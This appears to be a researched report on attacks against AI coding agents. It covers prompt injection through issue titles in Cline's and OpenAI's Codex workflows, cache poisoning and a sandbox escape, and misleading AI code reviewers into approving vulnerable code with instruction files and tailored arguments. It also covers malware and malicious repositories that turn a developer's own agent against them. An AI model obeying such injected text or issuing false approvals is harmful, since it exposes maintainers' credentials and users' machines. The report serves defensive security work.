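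### From the first report to the unauthorised release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan makes three more attempts to reach Cline and gets only an automatic-looking reply with a ticket number |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly runs fail in a way that suggests someone has poisoned the cache |
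| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; within 30 minutes, Cline removes the workflow and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous person emails Khan, claiming to have working npm and Open VSX credentials; Khan passes this on to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced every publishing credential |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes cline@2.3.0 on npm with a token that Cline had failed to revoke |
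| 17 February, 11:23 to 11:30 a.m. | Cline publishes version 2.4.0 and marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

The unauthorised version remained available for about eight hours. It contained one added instruction, which caused npm to install OpenClaw, another AI agent, on the user's machine. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project, but Cline's users hadn't asked for it. Cline compared the package with the previous version and found that the program itself was identical. SafeDep's own comparison, in *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, found changes only in the file that holds the version number and installation instructions.

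AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces a report from StepSecurity, a company that watches npm for suspicious packages. StepSecurity's system flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. But Cline didn't deprecate it until 2:30 p.m. on the American east coast, so developers there could install it throughout the working morning.

The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) attributes the widely repeated figure of roughly 4,000 downloads to StepSecurity. The figure is plausible because Socket, another security company, put Cline's usual traffic at around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in an average eight hours.

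It is a count of downloads, however, and the number of affected people could be much lower. Automated builds and security scanners also download packages, and one developer may download the same version several times. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News. The title *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* is therefore an overstatement, since nobody has published a count of machines.

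The harm was small because of what the attacker chose to install. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low, partly because the installation didn't start OpenClaw's background service. But npm would have run any other command in the same place, including one that stole the developer's credentials. SafeDep suspects that the attacker wanted to prove the attack was possible, but nobody has established the attacker's identity or motive.

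### How the attacker probably got the token

The strength of the evidence varies a great deal from step to step, though many accounts present the theft as a single proven chain from an issue title to the npm release.

Khan showed that a stranger's issue title could make Claude run code in a copy of Cline's workflow. He worked out the remaining steps from Cline's public workflow files and his earlier research on caches. In a later update quoted by the AI Incident Database, he says he did no overt testing on Cline's own repository, so his tests don't explain the failed nightly runs there.

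Those failures are the best evidence that an attacker used the cache. Khan had published Cacheract, a proof-of-concept program that automates cache poisoning and hides in the clean-up step of GitHub's checkout action. When Cacheract malfunctions, that step fails without printing anything, which rarely happens otherwise. Khan found this silent failure in several of Cline's nightly runs, including runs of the workflow that published to npm. The cache also seemed to lack the dependencies it should have contained. He concludes that someone had poisoned Cline's caches and may have used his program to do it.

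The failed runs don't show how that person first got code onto a runner. Khan considers the triage workflow the most obvious way in but says this is unclear. A failed clean-up step also doesn't prove that the attacker obtained a token during that run. The anonymous email of 10 February fits the theory, since its sender claimed to have a working npm credential and someone used one a week later. But nothing published so far proves that the sender and the publisher were the same person.

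In Cline's post-mortem, Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done at each stage and says that a third party used the surviving token, but he doesn't identify the issue that started the attack or the run in which the token was stolen. SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the theft happened. The triage agent remains the most likely starting point because it was open to everyone and led to the workflow that held the token, and none of these accounts offers evidence for another route.

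### Why the token survived the clean-up

Cline still had a chance to prevent the release after the theft. When it replaced its credentials on 9 February, it revoked the tokens for the two extension stores, but for npm someone deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. Cline then checked npm's page for managing an organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but it didn't list the exposed one, so the revocation appeared complete.

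Khan forwarded a warning the next day, and Cline replied that it had revoked all the old tokens and had found no unauthorised releases up to 9 February. The lack of unauthorised releases didn't rule out a working stolen token, because an attacker can keep one without using it. Cline later acknowledged to Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

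After the release, Cline began requiring staff to verify a revocation by testing the credential itself or matching its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page.

### What Cline and GitHub changed

Cline removed its AI triage workflows and decided that any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and no shell. It also stopped using the cache in every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Releases are a little slower because each one downloads its dependencies again, but a triage job can no longer supply files to a release job through the cache.

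Cline also stopped storing a long-lived token for npm. The release workflow now proves its identity to npm and gets a short-lived credential. Each package carries an attestation, a signed record of the source code and workflow run it came from. Version 2.3.0 had none. Plate advises maintainers who make this switch to also disable publishing with ordinary tokens, since an old token could otherwise still be used to publish.

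Short-lived credentials would have prevented the release of 17 February, because a token stolen around the start of the month would have expired. They don't prevent an attack in which a poisoned cache runs code inside the release job. *The TanStack Supply Chain Attack* (Vaughan, 2026) describes such an attack in May 2026 on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. Without using any AI agent, the attacker ran a script through a pull request in a workflow with the `pull_request_target` trigger. The script saved a poisoned package store to the cache, and the real release workflow loaded it. The attacker's program then took the short-lived credential from the runner's memory and published packages with valid attestations. The attestations correctly identified the workflow that produced the packages, but that workflow had used the attacker's files.

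For the same reason, removing the cache from the release workflow did more to close the suspected route into Cline than changing the type of token. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate identity, so that a credential stolen from the nightly workflow couldn't publish a regular release.

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has given a run read-only access to the cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event and the run uses the default branch's cache. A workflow that starts on any new issue meets both conditions, so a triage job like Cline's could still restore files from the cache but not save files to it.

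The change doesn't cover every agent that reads outsiders' text. Workflows that run on a schedule or that a maintainer starts by hand can still write to the default branch's cache. An agent that works through the day's new issues every night reads the same untrusted text as Cline's did, but GitHub treats its trigger as trusted. For such cases, GitHub has since added a `cache-mode` setting that lets a maintainer restrict the cache for a workflow or a single job. GitHub's original proposal offered write access, read access or none, with write access as the default so that existing workflows would keep working. Under that design, a maintainer who doesn't know about the problem would get no protection.

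### The same chain in OpenAI's repository

On 11 November 2026, Worty and Madder (2026) described a similar route through OpenAI's public Codex repository in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*. They work for Depi, which sells software that finds weak points in the packages a project depends on. Depi's product had flagged a possible prompt injection in the repository, but its customers thought the warning was a false alarm.

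The attack began with the workflow that labelled new issues, which any GitHub user could trigger. *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the research, describes the later steps. Text in an issue caused Codex to run shell commands. The researchers then escaped the agent's sandbox, which let them read the memory of the runner's processes. There they found the GITHUB_TOKEN and a separate cache credential, neither of which was in the agent's environment.

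The cache credential would let an attacker plant a file for a more privileged workflow that builds and tests Codex. That workflow would restore the file and run it during its tests. In the last stage, the attacker would create a fake release of Codex and wait for a maintainer to delete it. The deletion would start a workflow the attacker had prepared, which could obtain a short-lived credential to publish the official npm package.

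| Link in the chain | Cline | OpenAI's Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Title of a new issue | Title and body of a new issue |
| Limits on the agent's commands | None that kept it from the cache | A sandbox, which the researchers escaped in their tests |
| Workflow that would restore the poisoned cache | Nightly release | Build and test workflow |
| Credential for publishing | Long-lived npm token | Short-lived credential from npm's trusted publishing |
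| Unauthorised release | cline@2.3.0 | None known |

In both repositories, the first job had few permissions and the path to a release went through the cache. OpenAI protected both ends of that path better, with a sandbox around the agent and no permanent npm token to steal. An attacker there would have needed more steps and a maintainer's unwitting help.

Worty and Madder claim that the vulnerability gave them control over the publishing pipeline for OpenAI's official package, but the evidence in Antipov's account does not fully support this. Depi ran commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment, and did not publish a malicious version of Codex. It also tested the sandbox escape with a setting that lets the agent write to its workspace, whereas OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only setting. Antipov concludes that nobody has fully proved that the whole chain would work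 against OpenAI's original configuration.

GitHub's change to the cache in June adds to the doubt, because a default-branch run started by a stranger's issue can no longer write to it. The attack would have needed some other permission or had to happen before the change. Antipov notes that the cache step depends on the workflow's permissions. The research is good evidence that an attacker could combine these weaknesses, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's package was open to takeover when Depi published its findings.

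Depi reported the chain through Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports for companies, and OpenAI allowed Depi to publish its findings. OpenAI replaced the agent in the labelling workflow with a call to a model that has no tools for running commands, so an outsider can no longer use the workflow to reach the runner's memory or the cache. OpenAI paid an initial reward of $1,000 and was still deciding on the final amount in mid-November. Antipov found no sign that anyone had tampered with the official package, and Codex users didn't need to install a fix.

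## Deceiving an agent that reviews code

If an agent reviews pull requests, an attacker may be able to get harmful code into a project without a credential or shell access. The attacker can submit code with a security flaw and steer the agent into a favourable review. The agent then fails to report the flaw, or accepts a false explanation of why the code is safe, without leaking anything or running an unusual command.

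### When a wrong review matters

The harm depends on how the project uses the review. If the agent only posts an advisory comment, a maintainer still decides whether to merge, and a misleading comment matters only if the maintainer relies on it. If the agent's approval is a check required for merging, deceiving the agent removes one obstacle, though the project may also require a person's approval. The risk is greatest when a workflow automatically merges whatever the agent approves, because no person looks at the code first.

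Organisations differ widely on whether humans should review code. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company StrongDM tells its agents "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Guidelines from Debian, which produces a version of Linux, and OWASP, a software security organisation, require human review of every pull request.

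### An instruction to ignore the flaw

One of GitInject's instruction-file attacks made the reviewing agent overlook a security flaw. The pull request adds a module meant to protect a website against forged form submissions. The site puts a secret token in each form and accepts a submission only if the same token comes back. The module compares the two tokens with Python's `==` operator, which can stop at the first character that differs, so a guess with more correct characters at the start may take slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the delay precisely enough could work out the token piece by piece. Programmers avoid this with a function such as `hmac.compare_digest`, whose timing doesn't reveal where the difference is. The module includes a false comment that its comparison works this way.

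In a baseline run, Claude reviewed the module and reported the unsafe comparison. Isbarov and colleagues then added a CLAUDE.md file to the pull request, with instructions not to report comparison operators in security code because a separate security team reviewed those modules. This time, Claude wrote that the code handled token comparison appropriately, and it raised only issues unrelated to security.

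This instruction has the authority of an instruction file, and it is harder to recognise as an attack than a request to publish a credential. This is because real projects divide reviews between teams, so an agent would often be right to follow such a rule. The review still lists other problems, so a maintainer could easily think it was thorough.

Restricting the agent's tools or tokens doesn't stop the attack, because the agent only has to read code and post a comment, which every reviewer must be able to do. Such restrictions can block a harmful action, but here the harm comes from the agent failing to give a warning. Isbarov and colleagues stopped the checkout step from saving its token in one test and limited the agent's commands in another. All four of their attacks on the reviewer's judgment succeeded in both tests.

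### Arguing that the flaw is an improvement

An attacker can also mislead the agent without giving it instructions. A pull request's description normally explains why the change is needed, and the attacker can use it to argue for harmful code. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos et al., 2026) reports two experiments on this tactic.

The first tested how a prompt's wording affects a model's judgment. Six models examined 247 files with a known vulnerability and 250 repaired files under five versions of the prompt, for a total of 14,910 queries. GPT-4o mini flagged 97.2% of the vulnerable files when the prompt didn't mention security, but 3.6% when the prompt stated that the file had no vulnerability of the relevant type. Between the same two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection rate fell from 97.4% to 75.5%, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell only from 95.7% to 88.8%.

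The high rates under the neutral prompt overstate how well the models detected vulnerabilities. GPT-4o mini also flagged about 97% of the repaired files, and even Opus 4.5 flagged 88%, though some of those alarms concerned other, real bugs. When they flagged vulnerable files, all the models except Opus 4.5 gave the wrong reason most of the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reassuring words make models less likely to report a problem, but weaker evidence that such words make models overlook flaws they would otherwise understand.

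The second experiment was closer to a real attack. Alexopoulos and colleagues chose 33 vulnerabilities that 20 open-source projects had already fixed, and prepared pull requests that undid the fixes. Claude Code reviewed 17 of them using the projects' own review prompts, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service, reviewed the other 16. All the reviews took place in private copies of the projects.

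Stock phrases, such as a claim that an expert had written the code, turned only one rejection into an approval in 264 tests, and that result didn't hold up when the researchers repeated the review. Some phrases made the agent more suspicious. Claude Code wrote in one review that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments."

Tailored arguments worked much better. The researchers had a language model write an argument for each change and revise it after every rejection, using the reviewer's objections. The table shows how many pull requests each reviewer had approved by each stage.

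| Reviewer | Neutral description | First tailored argument | After up to ten revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 17 of 17 |
| CodeRabbit | 3 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

In total, 32 of the 33 changes passed. Four passed without any persuasion, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit. The reviewers first rejected the other 29, but 28 of those eventually passed. Each attempt cost less than $2 on average.

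One successful pull request description contained a formal proof that nobody could bypass the authorisation rules of Strapi, a content management system. The proof assumed the protection that the pull request removed, yet Claude Code rated the change's security 10 out of 10. CodeRabbit's reviews reveal the text searches it uses to verify code, so the attacking model could put the expected text in a comment. The search then found that text, although the program was as vulnerable as before.

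The attack worked better when the model could revise its argument in response to the reviewer's objections. For the 17 changes that passed only after revision, the researchers also generated ten new arguments for each without showing the model any reviews. These arguments got only seven of the changes accepted, and none of the accepted versions passed all five repeat reviews. With revision, about three quarters of Claude Code's repeat reviews and two thirds of CodeRabbit's still approved the accepted version. As with JAW, the attacker can do all of this on a private copy.

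Hiding the description, the commit message and the code comments from the reviewer restored all 28 rejections. Hiding only the description stopped 16 of the 32 successful attacks. Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this defence only on successful attacks, so the results don't show how well an agent judges honest changes when it can't read the author's reasons.

*SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,062 pull requests that brought back old vulnerabilities, using 15 kinds of misleading description. The most effective descriptions made claims that the agent couldn't check in the repository, such as an earlier approval or a need for compatibility with other software. The weaker models rejected fewer than 35% of the changes with those two claims. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected most changes whatever the description claimed.

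These rates would probably be higher on a random sample of harmful changes, because Melo and colleagues kept only pull requests that had fooled at least one of two small models. But the attacker in their test had just one attempt at each one and couldn't respond to a rejection.

### Fixing the reported problem but keeping the flaw

Hiding the pull request's description doesn't help if the attacker changes the code instead. A reviewer that rejects a pull request usually explains what is wrong so the author can fix it. An attacker can fix only what the reviewer describes and leave another way to exploit the same weakness.

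*Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (Gong, Zhang et al., 2026) gives an example from SEND, a package that serves files over the web. The vulnerable version let visitors read files outside the folder it was meant to serve. The AI reviewer found a faulty check on file paths and asked for a stricter one, which the attacker added. The reviewer tested the new check, found that it blocked the forbidden paths, and approved the change. But the program still followed symbolic links (files that point to other locations), so a link inside the folder could expose a file outside it.

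Gong and colleagues tested this approach on 159 disclosed vulnerabilities from 132 repositories, each with a working exploit. They counted an attack as successful only if the reviewer approved the code and an exploit still worked on it. Claude Sonnet 5 was the attacker. The reviewers were Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, which could run the code, and each attack got at most five reviews. For comparison, they also tried three attacks that changed only descriptions or comments, including versions of those from Alexopoulos and colleagues and Melo and colleagues.

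| What the attacker changed | Approved by Sonnet 5, of 159 | Approved by GPT-5.5, of 159 |
|---|---|---|
| The code, after each rejection | 33 (20.8%) | 25 (15.7%) |
| The title and description, after each rejection (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | 13 (8.2%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| The description, in up to five separate attempts (Melo and colleagues) | 7 (4.4%) | 2 (1.3%) |
| A reassuring comment in the code, after each rejection | 2 (1.3%) | 2 (1.3%) |

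The attack from Alexopoulos and colleagues succeeded far less often when Gong and colleagues tested it than in the original study, where nearly every change passed. Newer models may explain part of the difference, but Gong and colleagues also allowed fewer attempts, let the attacker edit only the title and description, and let the reviewer run the code. A maintainer therefore can't assume that either success rate applies to their own reviewer.

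Ten of the 33 successes against Sonnet 5 came at the first review, before the attacker had received any feedback. The attacker had advantages that a real one might lack. It started with a working exploit, and a revision that accidentally removed the vulnerability didn't count as one of its five reviews. When the attacking model refused to take part, the researchers started a new session.

The figures in the table come from attackers that could use only one method. When the attacker could revise the code, rewrite the description and reply to the reviewer, Sonnet 5 approved 70 of the 159 changes, or 44%. In one of these cases, the attacker fixed part of a flaw and claimed that the fix covered the rest. The reviewer accepted the claim without tracing what the code did.

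More detailed feedback also helped the attacker. When the feedback was only a verdict, the code-revision attack succeeded 19 times against Sonnet 5. Adding the location of the problem raised this to 25, and adding an explanation raised it to 33. Gong and colleagues suggest that reviewers withhold these details once they find a security problem, but honest contributors need them too. The researchers cite an earlier study in which explanations raised the share of rejected patches that coding agents repaired from 8% to 21%. Withholding details also does little against an attacker who can run the same reviewer on a private copy and read the full feedback.

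### Stricter reviewers

Gong and colleagues tested five stricter reviewers against the 33 attacks that had deceived Sonnet 5. The attacker could again revise its code after each rejection. The costs are for reviewing all 33 pull requests; the original reviews cost $12.

| Change to the reviewer | Attacks stopped, of 33 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a different model, Claude Fable 5.1 | 18 | $96 |
| Run a static-analysis tool and resolve its warnings | 20 | $50 |
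| Inspect the whole change again in every round | 22 | $53 |
| Check whether the revision removes the root cause | 23 | $52 |
| Run the known exploit before approving | 29 | $73 |

Static analysis examines code for known kinds of mistake without running it. The last option is an ideal case, since a reviewer rarely has a ready-made exploit for the flaw. Even then, four attacks succeeded, partly because the exploit didn't cover every path or type of input. All five stricter reviewers, like the original, approved the developers' genuine fixes for the same 33 vulnerabilities, so the extra checks caused no false rejections in this small set.

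The table probably overstates how much the stricter reviews add. The researchers selected these 33 attacks because they had already got past the original reviewer, and did not run that reviewer on them again. Since a model's verdict can vary between runs, a second run of the original reviewer might have stopped some of them too.

### The other checks before a merge

Most projects require more than an agent's approval before they accept a change. Alexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a deceived agent is only one weakened check among several when people, automated tests and static analysis also review the code. Their success rates, like those of Gong and colleagues, measure how often the agent approved harmful code, so they don't estimate how often such code would reach a release.

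Tests offer limited protection because they mostly check that a program does what its users expect. The token comparison in GitInject gives the correct answer with either method, so a test that checks only the answer would pass. Gong and colleagues' benchmark contains 159 vulnerabilities whose unfixed code passed every functional test that the fixed code passed. They selected the vulnerabilities for this property, so the benchmark can't measure how often tests catch a returning vulnerability.

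None of these attack studies tested human reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect people to find their generated descriptions suspicious. An attacker also can't test a deception on a maintainer as easily as on a copy of the agent. But Alexopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which deliberately flawed patches got past some of the Linux kernel's reviewers.

People may also be reviewing less code, and less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in open-source AI research projects. As signs of AI automation increased, people reviewed a smaller share of pull requests and left fewer comments per line of code. The difference in review rates between AI-written and other pull requests disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very active contributors may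 account for it. The study measured AI's role in writing code, so it doesn't show that people reviewed less because an agent had already reviewed the code.

The survey by Newman and colleagues gives more direct evidence of how reviewers use an agent's comments. It drew 2,590 responses from developers at a large software company in July and August 2026, and 93% of them had seen a review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing. Among the 1,202 who described how they responded to AI-generated comments, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid, and 4% said they mostly ignored them. These results are self-reported and concern reviews of colleagues' code, and people may be more careful with a stranger's code.

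Checking an agent's comments, as most of these developers appear to do, protects a reviewer from false alarms but not from flaws that a deceived agent misses. In the GitInject example, the agent didn't warn about the token comparison, so a maintainer had no comment to check. The maintainer would have to find the flaw independently, but 57% of the developers said they used AI comments to understand a pull request or decide where to look.

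## Coding agents turned against their own users

Many developers also run coding agents on their own computers. The agent normally runs under the developer's account, so it can read the developer's files and use their credentials. These may include keys for signing in to servers, tokens for GitHub and npm, and credentials for the company's cloud services.

An attacker needs a way onto a developer's machine before they can misuse the agent there, whereas they can start many CI agents by opening an issue. In the best-documented cases, attackers got in through a tampered release of a tool the developer had installed, a repository the developer had copied, or a plugin for the agent.

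### Tampered releases of Amazon Q and Nx

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's coding assistant. In July 2025, someone added malicious code to the public repository of its extension for the VS Code editor, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker was able to commit the code because a GitHub token in the configuration of the project's build service had more access than it should have.

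The malicious code ran when the extension started. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), it was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line tool on the same machine, so the attacker planned to use the victim's own assistant. AWS doesn't say what the assistant was meant to do. The code passed through AWS's release process, but the attacker's syntax error made the call fail, and AWS reports no changes to any customer's systems. AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0.

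A similar attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, succeeded a month later. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week at the time, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025). One of Nx's workflows pasted the title of each pull request into a shell command and used the `pull_request_target` trigger, so an outsider could run commands through script injection.

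According to Nx's security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025), the maintainers removed the workflow from the main branch within a day, but they believe the attacker opened a pull request against an old branch that still contained it. The workflow had no npm publishing token, but its GITHUB_TOKEN could start another workflow that did. The attacker ran that second workflow with altered code, which sent them the token. GitHub's December 2025 change to the trigger closed the old-branch route.

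On 26 August 2025, the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx on npm, which removed most of them about four hours after the first release. Installing one ran a script that collected credentials and posted them, encoded, in a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. The script also changed the terminal's startup files so that opening a new terminal would ask for the user's password and then shut down the computer.

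The script also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It prompted them to search the disk for configuration files and other plain text, and to save a list of the files' locations without their contents. The advisory says the malware probably then read the listed files. The agent therefore did only the part of the theft that looked harmless, since a developer might make the same request. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* compares this with "living off the land", in which attackers use trusted tools already on a machine.

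The Nx case shows that attackers will use a victim's agent, but it's unclear how much the agents added to the theft. The malware already had the user's permissions and could search the disk without help, and Nx doesn't say how many of the leaked files an agent had found. Using an agent may let an attacker describe the files they want instead of programming every search, which would also reduce the amount of suspicious code a scanner could find.

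According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens, dozens of valid cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 files in the leaked data. Some victims didn't use Nx in any project. Their editor extension, Nx Console, installed the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so opening the editor while that version was malicious was enough to expose them.

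In *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, Strumpflohner says that the malicious packages lacked the attestations that Nx attached to its releases. Their absence helped the team see that the packages hadn't come from its release workflow, but npm still installed them. Nx has since replaced its npm token with short-lived credentials and now requires a person to approve each release. It also stopped Nx Console from installing the package.

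Pillar Security describes another attempt, a malicious editor extension published in 2026 that contained code for using local coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. The unauthorised Cline release installed another agent but didn't give it a task.

### Project settings that ran too early

Developers can normally copy a stranger's repository and look through it safely if they don't run anything in it. When a developer starts Claude Code in a new folder, a prompt asks whether they trust the folder. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, found that a repository's settings could make this prompt ineffective.

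Claude Code reads settings from a file in the repository so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration. Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point found three settings that an attacker could exploit.

| Setting | What an attacker could do with it | When it took effect | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks, which run commands at set points in a session | Run any command | After the user trusted the folder, with no further question | A clearer warning, August 2025 |
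| Automatic approval of MCP servers | Run any command as the server's start-up command | Before the user could read the trust question | Servers wait for the user's approval, September 2025 |
| The address for requests to the model | Receive the user's API key | Before the user answered the trust question | Requests wait for the user's answer, December 2025 |

In the first flaw, unlike the other two, the user had agreed to the trust question. But that question stated that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", and Claude Code normally asked before running a shell command, so a user could reasonably have expected to be asked again before a hook ran.

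The second flaw is CVE-2025-59536, which NVD's *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025) lists with a severity of 8.7 out of 10. The third is CVE-2026-21852, with a score of 5.3 according to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*. That score may understate the risk to a team, because a thief with an API key can run up charges and can also gain access to files in an Anthropic workspace that several developers share. Anthropic blocks downloads of files that users have uploaded, so Donenfeld and Vanunu used the key to have Claude copy a file, and they could then download the copy.

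To exploit any of these flaws, an attacker needed only to get a settings file into a repository and have someone start Claude Code there. They could publish a useful-looking project or add the file to a pull request. As with the .mcp.json flaw in Anthropic's action, the attacker didn't have to mislead the model. Starting Claude Code in a project was therefore dangerous even if the developer hadn't yet decided to run the project itself. Donenfeld and Vanunu demonstrated the flaws on their own machines and report no attacks on users.

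Other project files have caused the same problem. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how Claude Code could run a project's code before asking whether the user trusted the project. Claude Code checked which version of Yarn, a package manager, was installed, and Yarn loaded settings from the project that could name a program to run. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes how Amazon Q's editor plugins could automatically run commands from a project's configuration files, but only after the user had trusted the project. The trust question protects users only if the agent asks it before using any of the project's files and the user knows that agreeing may allow commands to run.

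### A setup script that fetches its commands

Once a developer trusts a project, an attacker can exploit the steps the agent normally takes to get it running. Hall and Engelbrecht demonstrated this for 0DIN, Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network, in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (2026).

The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The project's notes gave normal setup instructions, but its Python package would not start until it was initialised. Claude Code read the resulting error message and ran the command it contained. That command started a script that looked up a text record in DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and ran the record's contents as a command. The attacker controlled the record and used it to open a connection to the developer's machine, with all the permissions of the developer's account.

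An attacker would need only a public repository, a domain name and a developer willing to try the project. They could share a link to the repository in a job advertisement or a tutorial. They could change the command at any time by editing the DNS record, without leaving a trace in the repository's history.

The repository contained a script that fetched text from the internet and ran it unchecked, though it didn't contain the final command. A careful reader would find that script suspicious, and a scanner could look for the same pattern. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore overstate their case when they write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would ever catch the attack.

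A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have been compromised. The agent made it less likely that anyone would read the script first, because it treated the error as a routine problem to fix. Claude Code usually asks for approval before running a shell command, but this might not have helped much, since the developer would have seen only the ordinary-looking setup command.

This was a demonstration with no known victims. Hall and Engelbrecht don't say which model they used or how often the attack worked, and they report no fix. As in Khan's test on Cline's triage agent, the request was a normal part of software work, so training a model to refuse suspicious instructions may not prevent the attack. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show users everything a setup command will run, including the contents of scripts and anything the scripts download. An agent could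 do this for a short script like the one in the demonstration, but it would be much harder for a large program that downloads more code while it runs.

### Plugins that differed from the reviewed version

Developers can add tools and instructions to a coding agent by installing plugins from a marketplace. A plugin's code usually stays in its author's repository, so the author could change it after the marketplace has reviewed it. To guard against this, a marketplace can pin the plugin to a particular commit, a saved version of the code that Git identifies by a 40-character SHA. The agent is supposed to install only that commit.

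AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins pinned to a specific commit. All four asked git for the pinned commit but didn't verify that they had received it. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that an attacker who controlled a plugin's repository could use the commit's SHA as a branch name. Git might then supply the code on that branch, while the agent treated the installation as successful. This worked against Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. Gemini CLI had a related flaw in how it fetched commits.

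The attacker first needed control of a plugin's repository, either as its author or by taking it over. The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot also required a hosting service that allows branches with such names, as Bitbucket and privately run git servers do. GitHub rejects these names and pointed to that restriction in response to the report, but the researchers objected that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts.

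AIR calls the flaw "zero-click" because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the malicious code reaches existing installations when the marketplace moves the pin to a newer commit. The attack needs no action from the user, but the attacker must wait for the marketplace to move the pin.

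The malicious plugin would run with the same access as the employee using the agent. That is serious, but a malicious editor extension could often do as much. The attack is possible because the agents' makers trusted a download without checking it, which is an old kind of mistake, and it doesn't depend on the model's behaviour.

AIR reported the flaw to the vendors in June 2026. Anthropic fixed it in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. By 18 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had deprecated Gemini CLI and told users to move to its newer agent, Antigravity, so existing installations remained vulnerable. A marketplace can reduce the risk by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this doesn't help with the Gemini CLI variant.

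AIR had working exploits for all four agents, but Help Net Security reports no attacks on real users. AIR's claim that the flaw affected millions of agents therefore refers to agents that could have been attacked. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says customers who used them were safe.

The evidence that attackers could get control of popular add-ons is better. In earlier research, AIR built a malicious skill, a type of add-on for agents, that reached more than 26,000 agents. It also reported that 925 skills in active use had been hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. AIR says these findings, together with Plugin4Shell, prove the whole attack chain. But they come from separate projects, and neither shows anyone using a hijacked repository to get around a pin.

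Attackers can also publish a plugin that is malicious from the start and hope it goes undetected in the marketplace. JetBrains, which makes code editors, has published a list of malicious plugins from its own marketplace, many of them presented as AI coding assistants or code reviewers.

### How a developer's machine differs from a runner

| | Agent on a CI runner | Agent on a developer's machine |
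|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | Often an outsider, through an issue or pull request | Usually the developer |
| Credentials within reach | The job's token and secrets, plus anything else left on the runner | Whatever the developer's account can use, often across many projects |
| Who can intervene | Nobody, if the workflow runs without approval | The developer, if the agent asks first |
| What remains afterwards | Usually nothing, because GitHub discards the runner | Any program or key the attacker installed |

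A developer at the keyboard is less of a safeguard when the agent acts without asking first. AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) that two of its coding tools could run some commands, including file searches, without confirmation. An attacker could exploit this through a malicious file if the user had a chat session open and the agent accessed the file. Vendors have a good reason to make such exceptions, since developers would find it tedious to approve every file search, but attackers can exploit each one.

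The developer's wider access makes a successful attack more serious. The Nx malware could create a public repository under the victim's name because it used the developer's GitHub login. Unlike a GITHUB_TOKEN, such a login keeps working until the developer revokes it. Hall and Engelbrecht point out that an attacker with access to the machine can also install a backdoor to return later. Trent (2026) argues in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that developers should treat the agent as untrusted code because it has their privileges and can act with little review.

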